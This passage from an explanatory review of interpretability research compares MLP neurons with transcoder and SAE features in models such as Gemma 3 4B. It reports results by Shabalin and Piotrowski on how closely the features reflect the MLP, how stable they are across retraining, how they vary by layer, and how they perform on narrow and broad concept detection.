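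Shabalin and Piotrowski also make a stronger claim, that neuron features are possibly the only part of a transcoder that consistently reflects the MLP block. Their first argument uses the *Jacobian*, the matrix of rates at which each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP block's was about 0.3. Neuron features alone gave the same similarity, while all the other features together gave only about 0.05. This result is less surprising given that the Jacobian of an MLP block is a sum with one term per neuron, so a copy of a neuron matches one of the terms directly.

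Their second argument concerns stability. They trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted the features that appeared in both:

| Features in the transcoder | Found in both runs | Of these, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

More than 90% of the neuron features in the smallest and largest transcoders reappeared in the second run. Of the other features, about 9% reappeared in the smallest and about 1% in the largest. A million features therefore included only about as many stable ones as the layer has neurons, counting each neuron twice for its two signs. A name given to one of the remaining features may describe only an accident of training.

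This result doesn't hold for every kind of transcoder. In a JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features, 67,000 features were stable, but only 13,000 were neuron features. At least 80% of the stable features were something else, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't know what. Their finding that other features barely move from their random starting point also applies mainly to TopK transcoders. The strong claim therefore seems premature, but the weaker claim that transcoders recover many neurons is well supported.

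In another experiment, the encoder vectors were started near neurons instead of at random. At the end of training, 92% of the features still resembled a neuron, compared with 11% with random starts, and training reached the same loss faster. Evidently, two transcoders can do equally well with very different features, so the training objective does little to determine which features are learned.

### Layers, concepts and purposes

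Neurons do best in the second half of a model. In Gemma 3 4B, neuron features are almost absent from the early layers but account for over half of the activations from about the middle onwards, possibly because early neurons are more polysemantic.

Directions have an advantage for narrow concepts, such as a particular word pair. For each of 1,500 word pairs, Shabalin and Piotrowski took the best unit in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B and checked whether the text that activated it most contained the pair. It did for 75.6% of the pairs with a transcoder and for 0% with neurons. This isn't surprising, because there are far more possible word pairs than neurons. But the advantage depends heavily on how the transcoder is trained. In Qwen 3 4B, the rate was 21.7% for one transcoder and only 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder, against 0.6% for neurons. Mixture-of-experts models may narrow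 the gap, because they have many more neurons. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the rate for neurons in the specialised experts was 20.1%.

Neurons did better on broader properties, such as sentiment, toxicity or the language of a text. On 113 detection tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, the best single neuron beat the best single transcoder feature on 79, lost on 15 and tied on 19. A high score may not mean that a neuron is mainly about the property, since neurons could also separate the word-pair test examples well without being mainly about the pair. A direction can help even in a late layer when a neuron mixes a concept with others. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the neurons that help to translate the Russian word for "red" also respond to unrelated things, and some transcoder features combine two to four neurons into a cleaner representation of "red".

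The choice between neurons and directions depends on the purpose as much as on the concept. For changing one known variable with enough labelled examples, a direction found by DAS is the best choice on present evidence, provided that researchers check that it doesn't work through a path the model normally leaves unused. For surveying what a model represents without knowing what to look for, SAEs and transcoders provide more units than there are neurons, with labels that hold over more of each unit's activation range. But a feature's label is only worth recording if the feature reappears when the SAE or transcoder is retrained, a check that neurons don't need.

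Neurons are better for tracing how a model produced an answer in that they leave nothing out. When researchers keep only a few dozen units per layer, it is less clear whether neurons or transcoders are better. Without any correction, the most active neurons reproduced the behaviour of Gemma 3 4B worse than transcoders did. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained one extra matrix per layer to correct the output. With this correction, the neurons matched the model's predictions more closely than the transcoders did, but still reconstructed the MLP output less accurately. The matrices were trained to match the model's predictions, which transcoders ordinarily aren't, so the comparison favours the neurons and would be fairer if the transcoders had the same correction.
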